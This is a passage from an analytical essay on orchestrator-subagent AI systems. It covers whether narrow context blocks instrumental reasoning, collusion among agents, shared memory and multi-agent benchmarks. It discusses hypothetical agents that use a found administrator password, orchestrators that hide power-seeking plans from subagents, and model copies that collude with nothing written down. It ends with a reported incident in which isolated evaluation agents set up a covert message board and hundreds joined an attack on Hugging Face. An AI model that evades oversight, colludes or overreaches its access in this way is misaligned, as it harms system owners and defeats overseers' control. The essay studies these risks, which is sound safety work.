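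Cursor requires handoffs, which makes this kind of silence less likely, but a subagent hands off only when it finishes a task, and by then a sibling may have built on the wrong assumption. Cognition worked on each of its three problems separately and was still improving on them in April 2026. Yan's list of open questions includes how a subagent should report a discovery that should change its siblings' work. He gives no figures for how often any of this happened.

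A plan can also be held outside the agents. Anthropic sorts the ways of running several agents in Claude Code by whether Claude holds the plan, deciding turn by turn, or a script does. Cognition has a similar option, in which Devin writes a program that determines which agents run, in what order and with what instructions. A run can last up to seven days, and the software records each agent's result so that an interrupted run can resume without repeating finished work.

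A script like this outlasts every worker's context more reliably than a planner's notes do, but it is less flexible because, unless someone edits it, it can build later instructions from earlier results only in ways its author foresaw. While it runs, no agent doing the work needs to know the whole sequence.

### What the workers could have worked out

Both companies' reports support the limited conclusion that a system can have a plan for its whole task while the workers receive only their own parts. A worker's inability to describe the plan is therefore not evidence that the system lacks one.

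Research on human groups makes this less surprising. Grosz and Kraus (1993), in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities*, extended a formal model of shared plans to cover groups that contract out some of their actions. *Massively Shared Agency* argues that large joint activities usually include people who are not committed to the shared goals. These people are only partly like Cursor's workers, because they may understand the project but not care about it, while the workers supposedly don't know what it is.

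In Cursor's system, people had also created the planner role and told an agent to take charge of the whole task. The reports don't address whether a plan would form if every agent had only a narrow task. Runs as long as Cursor's were also unusual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* mentions a late-2025 study in which 68 per cent of agents in production use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

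It is also unclear how much the workers knew about the whole project. Lin used "unaware" to describe the role he gave them, and he did not measure what they knew. Each worker had a copy of the repository, which included the official specifications for HTML, CSS and JavaScript, so a worker that explored it could have inferred that the project was a browser. Lin wrote in his January post that new agents could still understand the code despite its size.

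One incident suggests that some agents knew about work beyond their own and took it into account. An agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to the browser although the project was building its own. As Lin remembered it in Willison's interview, the agent explained that other agents were still working on the engine and that it needed something to use until theirs was ready, when QuickJS could be removed. Lin does not say whether this agent was a worker or a planner, or how it knew about the others' work.

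Researchers could find out what workers can infer by interrupting them and asking what the project is for, what other agents are doing and what will probably come next. They could then compare workers that have the whole repository with workers that have only the files for their task, and check whether the ones that guess correctly also act differently. Neither company reports such a test. Cursor logged every agent message in its runs, so some of the evidence may already exist, but Lin does not mention searching the logs for it.

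## Whether narrow information prevents instrumental reasoning by the system

Cursor's root planner held a plan for its whole stream of work, while its workers, according to Lin, were unaware of the larger system. Lin's team wanted that plan, but a system of agents might also form plans nobody asked for, such as gaining access to more computers or avoiding being switched off. Subagents that know only their own parts seem poorly equipped to form such a plan, so the context fragmentation that harms their work might also make the system safer.

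### Why different goals lead to similar subgoals

Instrumental reasoning means choosing subgoals because they help to reach a further goal. Most of it is harmless, as when an agent opens a file to repair it. The worrying subgoals are those that would help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as protecting themselves from harm and acquiring resources, unless their designers deliberately counteracted them.

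Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at trading both do better with more computing power, and both fail if somebody stops them early.

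Even a very narrow goal can have this effect. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

### The argument from narrow information

An optimist could argue that dividing a task among subagents blocks this kind of reasoning at the level of the whole system:

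1. To reason instrumentally about the system's overall goal, something must know that goal and how the parts of the system could serve it.
2. The subagents do not know this.
3. They cannot find it out.
4. No other component knows it.
5. So the system does not reason instrumentally about its overall goal.

Anthropic, Cognition and Cursor write about reliability, speed and cost in their accounts of subagents, and do not make this argument. They mostly treat missing context as a fault to repair. Cognition does withhold context from its code reviewer, but to find more bugs.

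Drexler comes closer in a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which argues that highly advanced AI could consist of many services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text, rather than a single agent with broad goals of its own. Developers can limit what a service does by controlling what it reads, even if nobody understands its inner workings, because it cannot do a task that requires information it lacks. The limit also carries over to the other services it works with: "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have." Drexler recommends giving each system only the information relevant to its own problem, partly because this makes it harder for systems working on different problems to cooperate in deceiving people.

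Drexler thinks limits on a system's task matter more than limits on its knowledge. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) discussed dividing broad tasks among components with restricted abilities. In 2019 he added that some tasks need broad knowledge and can still be safe. A translation system does better if it knows about sport, history and chemistry, but its task still ends with the translated sentence. He also warns that services could together develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, even when the work is divided among them.

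The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a different argument about ignorance in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a system that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is a simulated town in which software gives each character's important memories to a model, which writes the character's plan for the next day. They argue that such agents are easier to control than other kinds of AI because people can state the goals in plain language and read the plans.

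They then consider what would happen if the underlying model developed its own goals. They argue that it would have no incentive to mislead and no way to identify which answers would steer the agent, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent and it has no information about how the agent is built. Running the agent does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. To pursue a long-term plan, the model would therefore have to store information about the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

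The first part of this argument does not fit current programming tools well. A subagent in Claude Code issues commands and reads the results, so its context shows that its replies cause actions. The point about memory fits better, because a subagent's context normally ends with its task. A plan it forms can outlast the task only if part of the plan reaches a file, a handoff or another agent.

### An orchestrator that knows the whole

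In most systems that developers describe, the orchestrator knows the overall goal. If it formed an unwanted plan, it could use subagents that did not know the plan's purpose. For instance, an orchestrator that sought more computing power could ask one subagent to list a company's idle machines and another to write a program that starts jobs on them. It would not have to tell either one why. The subagents' ignorance would not stop the plan, and would make them less likely to object to it.

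The best reply is that one planner is easier to inspect than many. Willison's screenshot of a Cursor run shows 9 planners with 111 tasks in progress. If only planners know enough to plan for the whole system, an overseer can concentrate on those 9 planners' traces.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give readable plans a great deal of weight. They start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the probability that humans lose control of AI with catastrophic results, given that somebody builds artificial general intelligence:

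0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The first factor is the probability that systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than systems that perform similarly without this safeguard. The second is the probability that some systems then receive inputs that lead them to seek power. The third is the probability that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and the last is the probability that this is an existential catastrophe.

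Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the third factor because people, or less capable AI systems, could read an agent's stored plans and disable it. They reduce it to 0.04 in one illustration and to 0.2 in another. With their reductions to the first two factors, the total falls from about 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent or 1.9 per cent. These numbers are judgements, not experimental results. The two totals differ by a factor of nearly forty, so even if the reasoning is right, readable plans could matter enormously or moderately.

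Inspecting an agent's written plan works only if the plan matches what the agent is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes justified an answer without mentioning the hint that had swayed them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that they could not reproduce this with GPT-4. All three models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

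An overseer also has to compare the plan with the work. Cursor's week-long browser run produced far more tool calls than people could read, so other AI systems would have to do much of the checking. An orchestrator that is easy to inspect can still reason instrumentally. The reply is a reason to think people would notice an unwanted plan, which is a weaker claim than the optimist's.

A developer can also build a system in which no model holds the overall plan. Drexler sketches one for engineering design. One component discusses the project with the user, another turns the discussion into technical specifications, and others propose and test designs. None is tasked with improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world. Drexler expects people to keep making the strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options.

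The scripts that direct subagents in Claude Code are somewhat like this. If a model wrote such a script, as Devin can, the model had the plan in its context while writing it. But someone can read the finished script before it runs, which makes the plan easier to inspect than one that a planner keeps revising.

### What a subagent can find out

A short brief makes it plausible that a subagent starts without knowing the overall goal. It does much less to stop the subagent from finding out. Let W be the facts about the whole task, B the brief, and F everything else that enters the subagent's context as it works, such as files and tool results. For a model whose training is fixed, information theory gives

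I(W; B, F) = I(W; B) + I(W; F | B)

The left side measures how much the subagent's full context reveals about the whole task. The first term on the right is what the brief reveals, and the second is what the rest of the context adds. Shortening the brief reduces only the first term. To keep the second small, a developer has to restrict the subagent's files and tools.

Programming tools often don't limit subagents to narrow information. Subagents in Claude Code can usually open the project's files, as Cursor's workers could, and the agent that added QuickJS to Cursor's browser knew about other agents' work. A shared store also adds to F if agents read what others write to it.

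A subagent can also draw on what it learned in training. Drexler's limit applies to information that is absent from both a system's training and its inputs during use, and a modern language model's training covers almost every kind of software. A subagent may therefore recognise a browser project from a folder of CSS tests alone. Drexler accepts that inference can blur the limits, but only to a degree, because nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language. Likewise, a subagent that recognises the browser still cannot infer which company will use it, or for what, unless its context contains some clue.

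The optimist can reply that developers could isolate subagents more strictly by giving each one only the files for its task, with no web access or shared storage. This would work well for some tasks. In Anthropic's customer-support example, an agent that receives only an order number could hardly work out which technical fault the customer reported.

However, subagents often need to know more than this to produce parts that fit, as the disagreement over file permissions in python-fsutil showed. This extra information does not always reveal the purpose. Two subagents could learn that a permission is text without learning who wants the package or why. Cognition's reviewer finds bugs without the user's instructions, which suggests that subagents can fill at least some useful roles without knowing the purpose. A developer may therefore be able to reduce conflicts while keeping subagents ignorant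 of the overall goal, though probably not in work where the purpose determines many small choices, such as designing the look of a game.

### Reasons that come from the subagent's own task

Even a perfectly isolated subagent can have instrumental reasons to seek access. Suppose it is told to make a set of tests pass, and the tests need a database whose password it wasn't given. If the subagent finds an administrator's password in an old file, using it would help complete the task. It doesn't need to know what the software is for or that other agents exist. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals, which may include making some tests pass.

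Drexler has a good reply to part of this, which is that long-term subgoals waste resources when a task has a limited scope and duration. A subagent whose work ends in ten minutes gains nothing by securing computing power for next year. Drexler adds that developers who optimise systems for efficiency will tend to remove such behaviour, and even the planning behind it.

That reply limits what a subagent has reason to seek, but the subagent still has reason to use the password, which helps within the ten minutes, and to avoid being stopped after five. Some narrow tasks also have no clear limit. Minsky's machine only plays chess, but it could use any amount of machinery in pursuit of the best possible game. An instruction to make one file of code run as fast as possible is similar, unless the brief also limits time and resources.

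Drexler's point about efficiency also depends on specialised systems. In his comparison, engineers who optimise a race car produce a vehicle that cannot carry a load of passengers. Today, the same general model often serves as both orchestrator and subagent. It may use few of its abilities as a subagent, but it still has the others.

A subagent that takes a password for its own tests is reasoning about its own part of the work, not the system's overall goal, so the optimist's conclusion could still be true. But it would be less reassuring, because the administrator whose password the subagent used has a security problem either way.

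### Outcomes that no agent plans

Requests that subagents make for local reasons can also add up. Suppose twenty subagents work on a company's software, each asks for access to a different database, and nobody withdraws the access afterwards. The system can then reach twenty databases, although each request was reasonable and no agent planned the combined access.

Drexler expects patterns like this and calls them tropisms, a word biologists use for growth towards light or water. He argues that each subgoal associated with instrumental convergence, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, can arise across a whole system from local incentives. Software that provides a valuable service tends to survive, for example, because people don't scrap it. He compares this with the global economy, in which the same goals are pursued though no single mind directs it.

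A tropism is less worrying than a plan when the system loses access to a resource. If an administrator withdrew access to all twenty databases, an agent planning for the whole system might look for another way in. Without such an agent, each subagent would try again only if its own task required it. Drexler likewise objects to treating these tendencies as the will of a single agent.

However, the difference can shrink over time. Drexler writes that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, or between rational planning and reactions shaped by blind evolution. Developers test many versions of a system and keep those that finish the most tasks. If versions that gain access early finish more tasks, repeated selection could favour behaviour that looks strategic, even though no developer or agent intended it.

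Several agents could also hold a plan together. The optimist's first premise requires knowledge of the whole, but it doesn't specify whether one component must have all of it. One subagent might know where a server is and another might have the password. If they can communicate and take account of each other's plans, which is Butterfill's condition for interconnected planning, they could act on a plan that neither could have formed alone. The optimist therefore has to show both that each agent lacks the knowledge by itself and that the agents cannot combine what they know. Attempts to keep agents apart can fail, as one did in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

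Drexler lists conditions that make it harder for AI systems to collude, meaning to cooperate secretly against their users. He had in mind systems that answer questions and criticise one another's answers, but the conditions also help in judging orchestrators and subagents.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Orchestrator-subagent systems |
|---|---|
| There are many agents | Usually three to five subagents at a time in Anthropic's Research, about 2,000 agents at the peak of Cursor's browser project |
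| Collusion fails unless every agent joins in | More likely when agents check one another than when each does only its own part |
| The agents have different histories or opposed aims | Their briefs differ, but they often run on the same model |
| Each agent decides once, and others cannot see most of its actions | Agents make many decisions in a row and may see one another's file changes |
| The agents lack common knowledge of their situation | Often true of subagents that have no common store |

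Only the last condition depends mainly on narrow information, and current systems meet the others unevenly. Using one model for many agents is a particular weakness. Drexler considers the extreme case of superintelligent systems that infer one another's existence and decide to collude without communicating. He argues that they would also correctly infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including critics, and conclude that deception was risky. If copies of one model were capable of such reasoning, they could correctly infer that many of the others were just like them. They might then reach the same plan separately, with nothing written down for an overseer to find.

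### Inability and lack of inclination

Conflicting work is evidence about what agents can do together. The mismatch in python-fsutil shows that two subagents coordinated poorly on an assigned goal, but it is weak evidence about whether they would have pursued other goals if they had coordinated well.

An agent may refrain from seeking power because it lacks the knowledge or skill, or because it has no inclination to do so. Developers are working to remove the inability by improving briefs and handoffs. If fragmentation keeps a system from forming unwanted plans, each improvement in reliability weakens that protection. A lack of inclination could survive these improvements.

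Better coordination does not make a system inclined to seek power, however. Drexler's translation system could learn far more about the world and still only translate. Researchers also disagree about whether capable agents would seek power by default. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a 2024 critique by J. Dmitri Gallow of the University of Southern California. He found gaps in the reasoning from an AI's goals to harmful means, and concluded that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but that claims of catastrophe as the default outcome are vastly overstated. If he is right, many systems would be safe for reasons unrelated to how much their subagents know.

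An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give the same agents the same job twice, once with narrow briefs and once with the full context. Both times, they would leave an administrator's password where the agents would find it and tell them not to use it. If only the agents with full context used it, narrow information would probably have been holding the others back. If both groups used it, local reasons would be enough to lead agents to do so. If neither did, the agents would seem to lack the inclination, at least for that job and that temptation. The studies of conflicting code cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they measure whether the parts work together and offer the agents nothing to gain by going beyond the task.

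### A harmful purpose that subagents cannot see

Narrow information also prevents a subagent from recognising that it is helping with something harmful. A subagent asked to list a company's employees cannot tell from its brief whether the list is for a conference or a fraud. If the brief included the fraudulent purpose, the subagent might refuse the task or report it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude for espionage while concealing the purpose of the work from it.

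Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini limit their argument to catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI, and set aside those that people cause deliberately. The philosopher Yum objects that there is "a broader conflict between alignment risk and misuse risk", because malicious people could also use well-aligned systems. Kirk-Giannini replies that he shares many of Yum's concerns, but that the original claim was about loss of control. Keeping subagents ignorant raises a similar conflict. Subagents that know less may be less able to form plans of their own, but they may also be more useful to someone whose plan they would reject if they understood it.

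A component with a wider view can supply the missing judgement. Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system uses, even when nobody can interpret its internal workings. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also requested help making a nerve poison that could be delivered in food, the combination could trigger a warning. Each service might receive only one of these requests, so the warning has to come from a component with access to all of them. A developer who restricts subagents' information therefore has a greater need for an overseer with information about the whole system, and has to decide how much power to give it.

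## What shared memory restores and what it does not

Withholding information from a subagent works only if the subagent can't get it another way. Shared memory provides another way in many systems, because it can hold a fact that a brief left out or a choice that another agent has made. That information can improve the result only if one agent records it, another reads it and sees why it matters, and an agent acts on it for the whole system.

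In the python-fsutil run, one subagent wrote a function that treated a file's permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that treated them as text. Recording both choices in a shared file would not have fixed the mismatch if neither subagent read it, or if both read it and each switched to the other's format. One agent has to be responsible for choosing the format for both.

### What different stores carry

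The common kinds of shared memory repair different gaps in the information passed from the orchestrator to a subagent, between subagents, or from a subagent back to the orchestrator.

| Kind | What it carries | Gap it can repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | An agent's actions and reasoning so far | All three | Long to read |
| Plan file | The overall goal and the division of work | Down to a subagent | Goes out of date unless someone revises it |
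| Task list | Who is doing what | Between subagents, mainly duplicated work | Waiting, if agents must take turns to edit it |
| Stored work products | Details that a summary would drop | Back up to the orchestrator | The reader must open the file and find what matters |
| Common repository | Choices already saved in the code | Between subagents | Overwritten files, merge conflicts, waiting |
| Direct messages | Questions and discoveries during the work | Between subagents | Distraction, and messages that come too late |

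A plan file is quick to read because it leaves out most of what the agents know. For very long jobs, Anthropic describes agents that summarise each finished phase and store the essential information outside their contexts. When an agent's context is nearly full, the agent can start a subagent with an empty context and hand over the work, along with whatever information it chooses to pass on.

Stored work products avoid that selection. When a subagent saves its full work and returns only a reference, as Anthropic suggests, the system also uses fewer tokens because it doesn't copy long outputs from one conversation to another. But the orchestrator still has to read the work to learn what it contains. If a subagent's financial report mentions on page nine that the figures exclude one subsidiary, the orchestrator learns this only by reading that far. The orchestrator, instead of the subagent,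 now has to recognise which details matter.

Messages can take up a lot of attention. Anthropic reports that early versions of its research agents distracted each other with excessive updates. If each of n agents posts an update of u tokens and every agent reads all the others, the group reads

n(n − 1)u

tokens in each round. With updates of 200 tokens, that is 76,000 tokens for 20 agents and almost 2 million for 100. An orchestrator that read the same updates on everyone's behalf would need only 4,000 or 20,000, but it would then have to decide which agents needed to know what.

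A common repository can also draw too many agents to one problem. At one stage, Cursor required the browser's code to be completely correct before every commit. Lin reports that a single typo could then halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in each other's way. They had all found the error, but nobody had decided which of them should fix it. Lin's team also tried an integrator, one agent that checked quality with a view of the whole project. Hundreds of workers had to pass their changes through it, and the team removed it because it became a bottleneck.

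### Cursor's shared file

Before Cursor introduced planners, it gave all its agents the same role and one shared file. The team thought planning ahead would be too rigid, because the best way to divide a large project is not obvious at the start. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task, and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

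The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while they still had it. Others tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock. More detailed instructions did not help. According to Lin, 20 agents slowed to the output of one to three and spent most of their time waiting. In his earlier post, he put their output at that of two or three agents.

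A lock does not have to slow agents down this much. If each agent holds the lock for a fraction f of its working cycle, the group can do at most the work of 1/f agents. An agent that works for 19 minutes and then spends one minute updating the file has f = 0.05, so in principle 20 agents could work at full speed. If the lock was the bottleneck for Cursor's agents, output equal to that of two or three agents means that they held it for between a third and a half of each cycle. Updating a line in a file should take far less time than that, which fits Lin's remark that the agents did not understand the significance of holding a lock.

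The team then removed the locks. Agents could read the file at any time, and the software rejected an agent's change only if someone else had altered the file since that agent last read it. This method, called optimistic concurrency control, reduced the overhead and was less fragile, but the agents were still confused. They also had a tool for waiting until another agent finished its work, but they rarely used it.

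The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the browser work from end to end, and Lin says work continued for long periods without progress. By this point the agents could easily read the shared file and see what the others were doing, but they produced no system-level plan because no agent had the job of acting for the whole project.

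This test used a shared task list, though, and a file containing a plan might have had a different effect. Lin gives no measurements of the unlocked version and reports no run that kept the same file and added only a leader. The planners in his later design held a plan for a whole stream of work, but that design also changed much else. Agents without a leader can also do more than Cursor's did, as the agents that shared a message board in July 2026 showed.

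### Facts that nobody mentions

In a real project it is often unclear which agent knew what. Researchers can control this by dividing the facts among the agents. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) did so in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using the hidden profile, a method from social psychology. Every member of a group receives the shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and at least one private fact. Together, the private facts reveal the right answer. The members do not know that their information differs.

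In one task, four agents choose between three places to go for safety. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

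The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. Across 15 models, groups chose the right answer 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, but scored 98.1 per cent when it had all the facts from the start.

More discussion did not solve the problem. On three of the tasks, groups based on GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds, at 23.3 per cent, and fell to 13.3 per cent with 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding about 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven, although the tasks differed by group size.

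Li, Naito and Shirado then made every agent reveal all its information in the first round. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could therefore understand and combine the facts once they had them. They had failed because they did not share their private facts, although they had a way to do so. A "secretary" agent that summarised each round helped less, because it could repeat only what the agents had already said. With it, Gemini reached 71.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 only 24.1 per cent.

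The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting scores were unusually low. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0 per cent over all 65 tasks, three times its starting score on these 18 tasks. The near-perfect scores after full disclosure are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the starting scores.

Real agents usually know too much to share everything. A more practical remedy used two rounds in which each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. Three models scored between 72.7 and 80.0 per cent this way on the same 18 tasks. An orchestrator could ask its subagents to include such facts and objections in their reports.

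Human groups make the same mistake. In the researchers' trials, people chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion and 60.4 per cent when each had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups discussed far more of what everyone knew than of what only one member knew.

These scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which the shared facts mislead, and kept most of them only if agents nearly always failed without pooling what they knew. An orchestrator also knows that it has given its subagents different briefs, whereas these agents were not warned that their information might differ. A warning alone may not be enough, however. When the researchers gave one to GPT-4.1 agents, the groups scored only 36.7 per cent on the three tasks.

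### Data that arrives but produces the wrong answer

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that they could not solve without data from one another. Each agent received a description of the task, an equal share of the data, and the rules for communicating. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, needed only one round of combining results. Others, such as sorting a list, could require information from every agent. Groups of 2 to 100 agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts, or a shared file system. The study ran 1,620 experiments across 30 tasks and three models.

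The total amount of data grew with the number of agents, so each agent's share stayed the same size. The researchers also gave all the data to a single agent. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, first for the single agent and then for the group.

| Agents in the group | Tasks with simple combining | Tasks with exchange among all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
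| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

The single agent got much worse as the data grew, which is when developers hope several contexts will help. The group still did worse than the single agent at every data size. All three models have open weights and are well behind the strongest current ones, so the scores themselves may be out of date.

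No model did best with shared files. Averaged over the three models, groups succeeded 23.2 per cent of the time with direct messages, 19.8 per cent with broadcasts and 19.0 per cent with shared files. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with files than with broadcasts, scoring 31.5 per cent against 40.4 per cent. The other two models did slightly better with files, although Liu and colleagues write that files did consistently worse. DeepSeek's agents opened one another's files at least as often as they received broadcasts, so their lower score with files was probably not due to too little reading.

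The researchers also went through logs to see where runs failed. In 37.2 per cent of the runs they classified, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 had contacted only 28 when it answered 208 instead of 114. In 28.6 per cent, the researchers confirmed from the logs that all the data had arrived, but the agents still calculated wrongly, in one case giving 619 instead of 620. In 29.9 per cent, the agents ended with different answers. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

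Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well and fail mainly at reasoning about what they have gathered. The calculation errors support this, but the most common fault was stopping gathering too soon. Those agents could have asked for the missing data but did not realise they needed it. Disagreement over the final answer is a failure of the third step, because some agents may have had the right answer even though the group never settled on one.

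Some groups did put one agent in charge without being told to. In a task that asked 20 agents to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent, which combined them. Cursor's agents were building a browser, which can't be reduced to one number, so they had no such obvious way to collect their results. On the hardest tasks in *Silo-Bench*, such a leader made the results worse because it had to process more data than it could manage, much like Cursor's overloaded executor.

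### Messages between two programmers

Programming adds a difficulty these puzzles lack, because agents must make choices as well as pool facts. *CooperBench* gives each pair of agents two features to build. The features can coexist, but the researchers' own solutions made conflicting changes to the code in 77.3 per cent of the 652 tasks. Each agent works in its own copy of the code and can send the other a message at any time, which the software adds to the recipient's next prompt.

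A message therefore always reached the other agent's context. Messaging greatly reduced merge conflicts for all the models tested, but it did not raise any model's success rate, so it did not narrow the gap with a single agent. The agents seem to have used messages to avoid editing the same lines of code, which does not make two features work together.

The researchers found problems at all three steps. Agents sent vague or inaccurate messages, or sent them too late to affect a decision. They left direct questions unanswered and duplicated work despite warnings. Even when messages were clear, agents broke explicit promises and ignored the places where they had agreed to connect their code.

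Agents may also be unable to check the claims in each other's messages. An agent might write that it has added a parameter to a function, but its partner cannot open the copy that contains the change. A shared repository would let the partner look at the function, but the agents could then overwrite each other's work, which separate copies prevent. The researchers report that in a few runs the agents coordinated well, by dividing roles or parts of the code between them or by negotiating, and that this often led to success.

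### A shared board compared with other designs

*Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) compared five ways of handling several tasks at once. All five used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the same basic agent software. The 150 test episodes mixed programming and office work, with new requests and corrections arriving partway through. Ten of them included requests for two changes to the same part of a program. The table gives the results of the first run.

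| Design | Episodes passed | Tokens per episode | Conflicting pairs passed after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session for everything | 66.0% | 2.44 million | 7 of 10 |
| One session that can start subagents | 68.7% | 2.77 million | 6 of 10 |
| A lead and workers with a shared board and mailbox | 60.0% | 3.80 million | 6 of 10 |
| A router that writes tasks for isolated workers | 72.0% | 6.36 million | 1 of 10 |
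| ClonAct, the researchers' own system | 74.7% | 3.45 million | 8 of 10 |

The shared board listed the state of each task, the files that agents had touched, and their findings. The agents could also message each other. This design passed fewer episodes than any other and used over 50 per cent more tokens than the single session. It passed 9 fewer episodes out of 150 than the single session, and Tian and colleagues do not report a statistical test of that difference. The result is good evidence that the board brought no overall benefit, but weak evidence that it did harm.

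The board may have reduced conflicts between the workers' code. In the router design, both workers passed their own tests for 9 of the 10 pairs, but only 1 pair still worked after merging. In one case, two requests each added an option to the same function in Jinja2, a Python package for filling in templates. Both versions passed their tests, but the second merge overwrote the first worker's option. With the board, 6 pairs still worked after merging. This advantage is uncertain because two more runs of the router passed 4 and 5 pairs, and the researchers did not repeat the board run.

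In ClonAct, when one agent touches code that another has changed, the software alerts the first agent and lets it inspect the other's work. In the Jinja2 case, the alert led to four inspections and a function with both options. The alert helps at the second step because an agent does not have to infer when another's work has become relevant.

ClonAct also requires a trial merge before an agent's changes reach the main version of the program. The agent combines its changes with the work already in the main version, using its own copy. If the changes touch unrelated code, they go through. If they conflict, the agent receives the other agent's changes and their purpose, and must resolve the conflict and pass the tests. If the text merges cleanly but both agents changed the same function or other named part of the code, ClonAct runs the tests for both features together.

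To separate the two mechanisms, Tian and colleagues added only the trial merge to the router design. Its workers still could not see each other's work while they wrote. The number of conflicting pairs that passed rose from 1 to 8, the same as ClonAct, and the two designs passed and failed the same episodes in a set of 20. In this test, live access to the other agent's work did not improve accuracy once the design required a check of the combined result. Live access may still save tokens, since the router with trial merges used about twice as many as ClonAct, but the router accounts for part of that difference.

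The evidence for the trial merge is weaker than it looks from the rise from 1 to 8. Over three runs, the full ClonAct system passed 63.3 per cent of the conflicting pairs and the ordinary router passed 33.3 per cent. With only ten different pairs, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.156). Tian and colleagues attribute the 63.3 per cent to the trial merge, but they ran the router with trial merges only once. They also designed both ClonAct and the benchmark. On all 150 episodes, ClonAct's lead over the ordinary router was not statistically significant.

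The single session in this study had no isolated workers, so it could read everything, and that caused a different problem. In 12 episodes, one task required the agent to change something while a related request asked only for a report. The user might say "do not modify business code" about the report, and the single session would read this, wrongly apply it to the other task as well, and stop changing code there. It passed 4 of these episodes, while ClonAct, which kept the two requests in separate contexts, passed 11.

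## What happened when isolated agents gained a shared message board

In those studies, researchers or developers set up the shared stores and told the agents how to use them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation made their own message board, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and traces. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, with a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

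### The test and the board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Each agent had its own task and its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an internal research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board.

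The sandboxes all used one internal service for installing software, and agents discovered they could leave text on it for others to read. Agents had done this during training since May, but OpenAI unknowingly erased their messages when it rebuilt the service in early July. On 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task decided the task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

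By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The figure of 700 comes from an automated classification that also counted preparatory work, such as searching for exposed login details, so some of those agents did not break into anything.

### A common aim, based on a mistake

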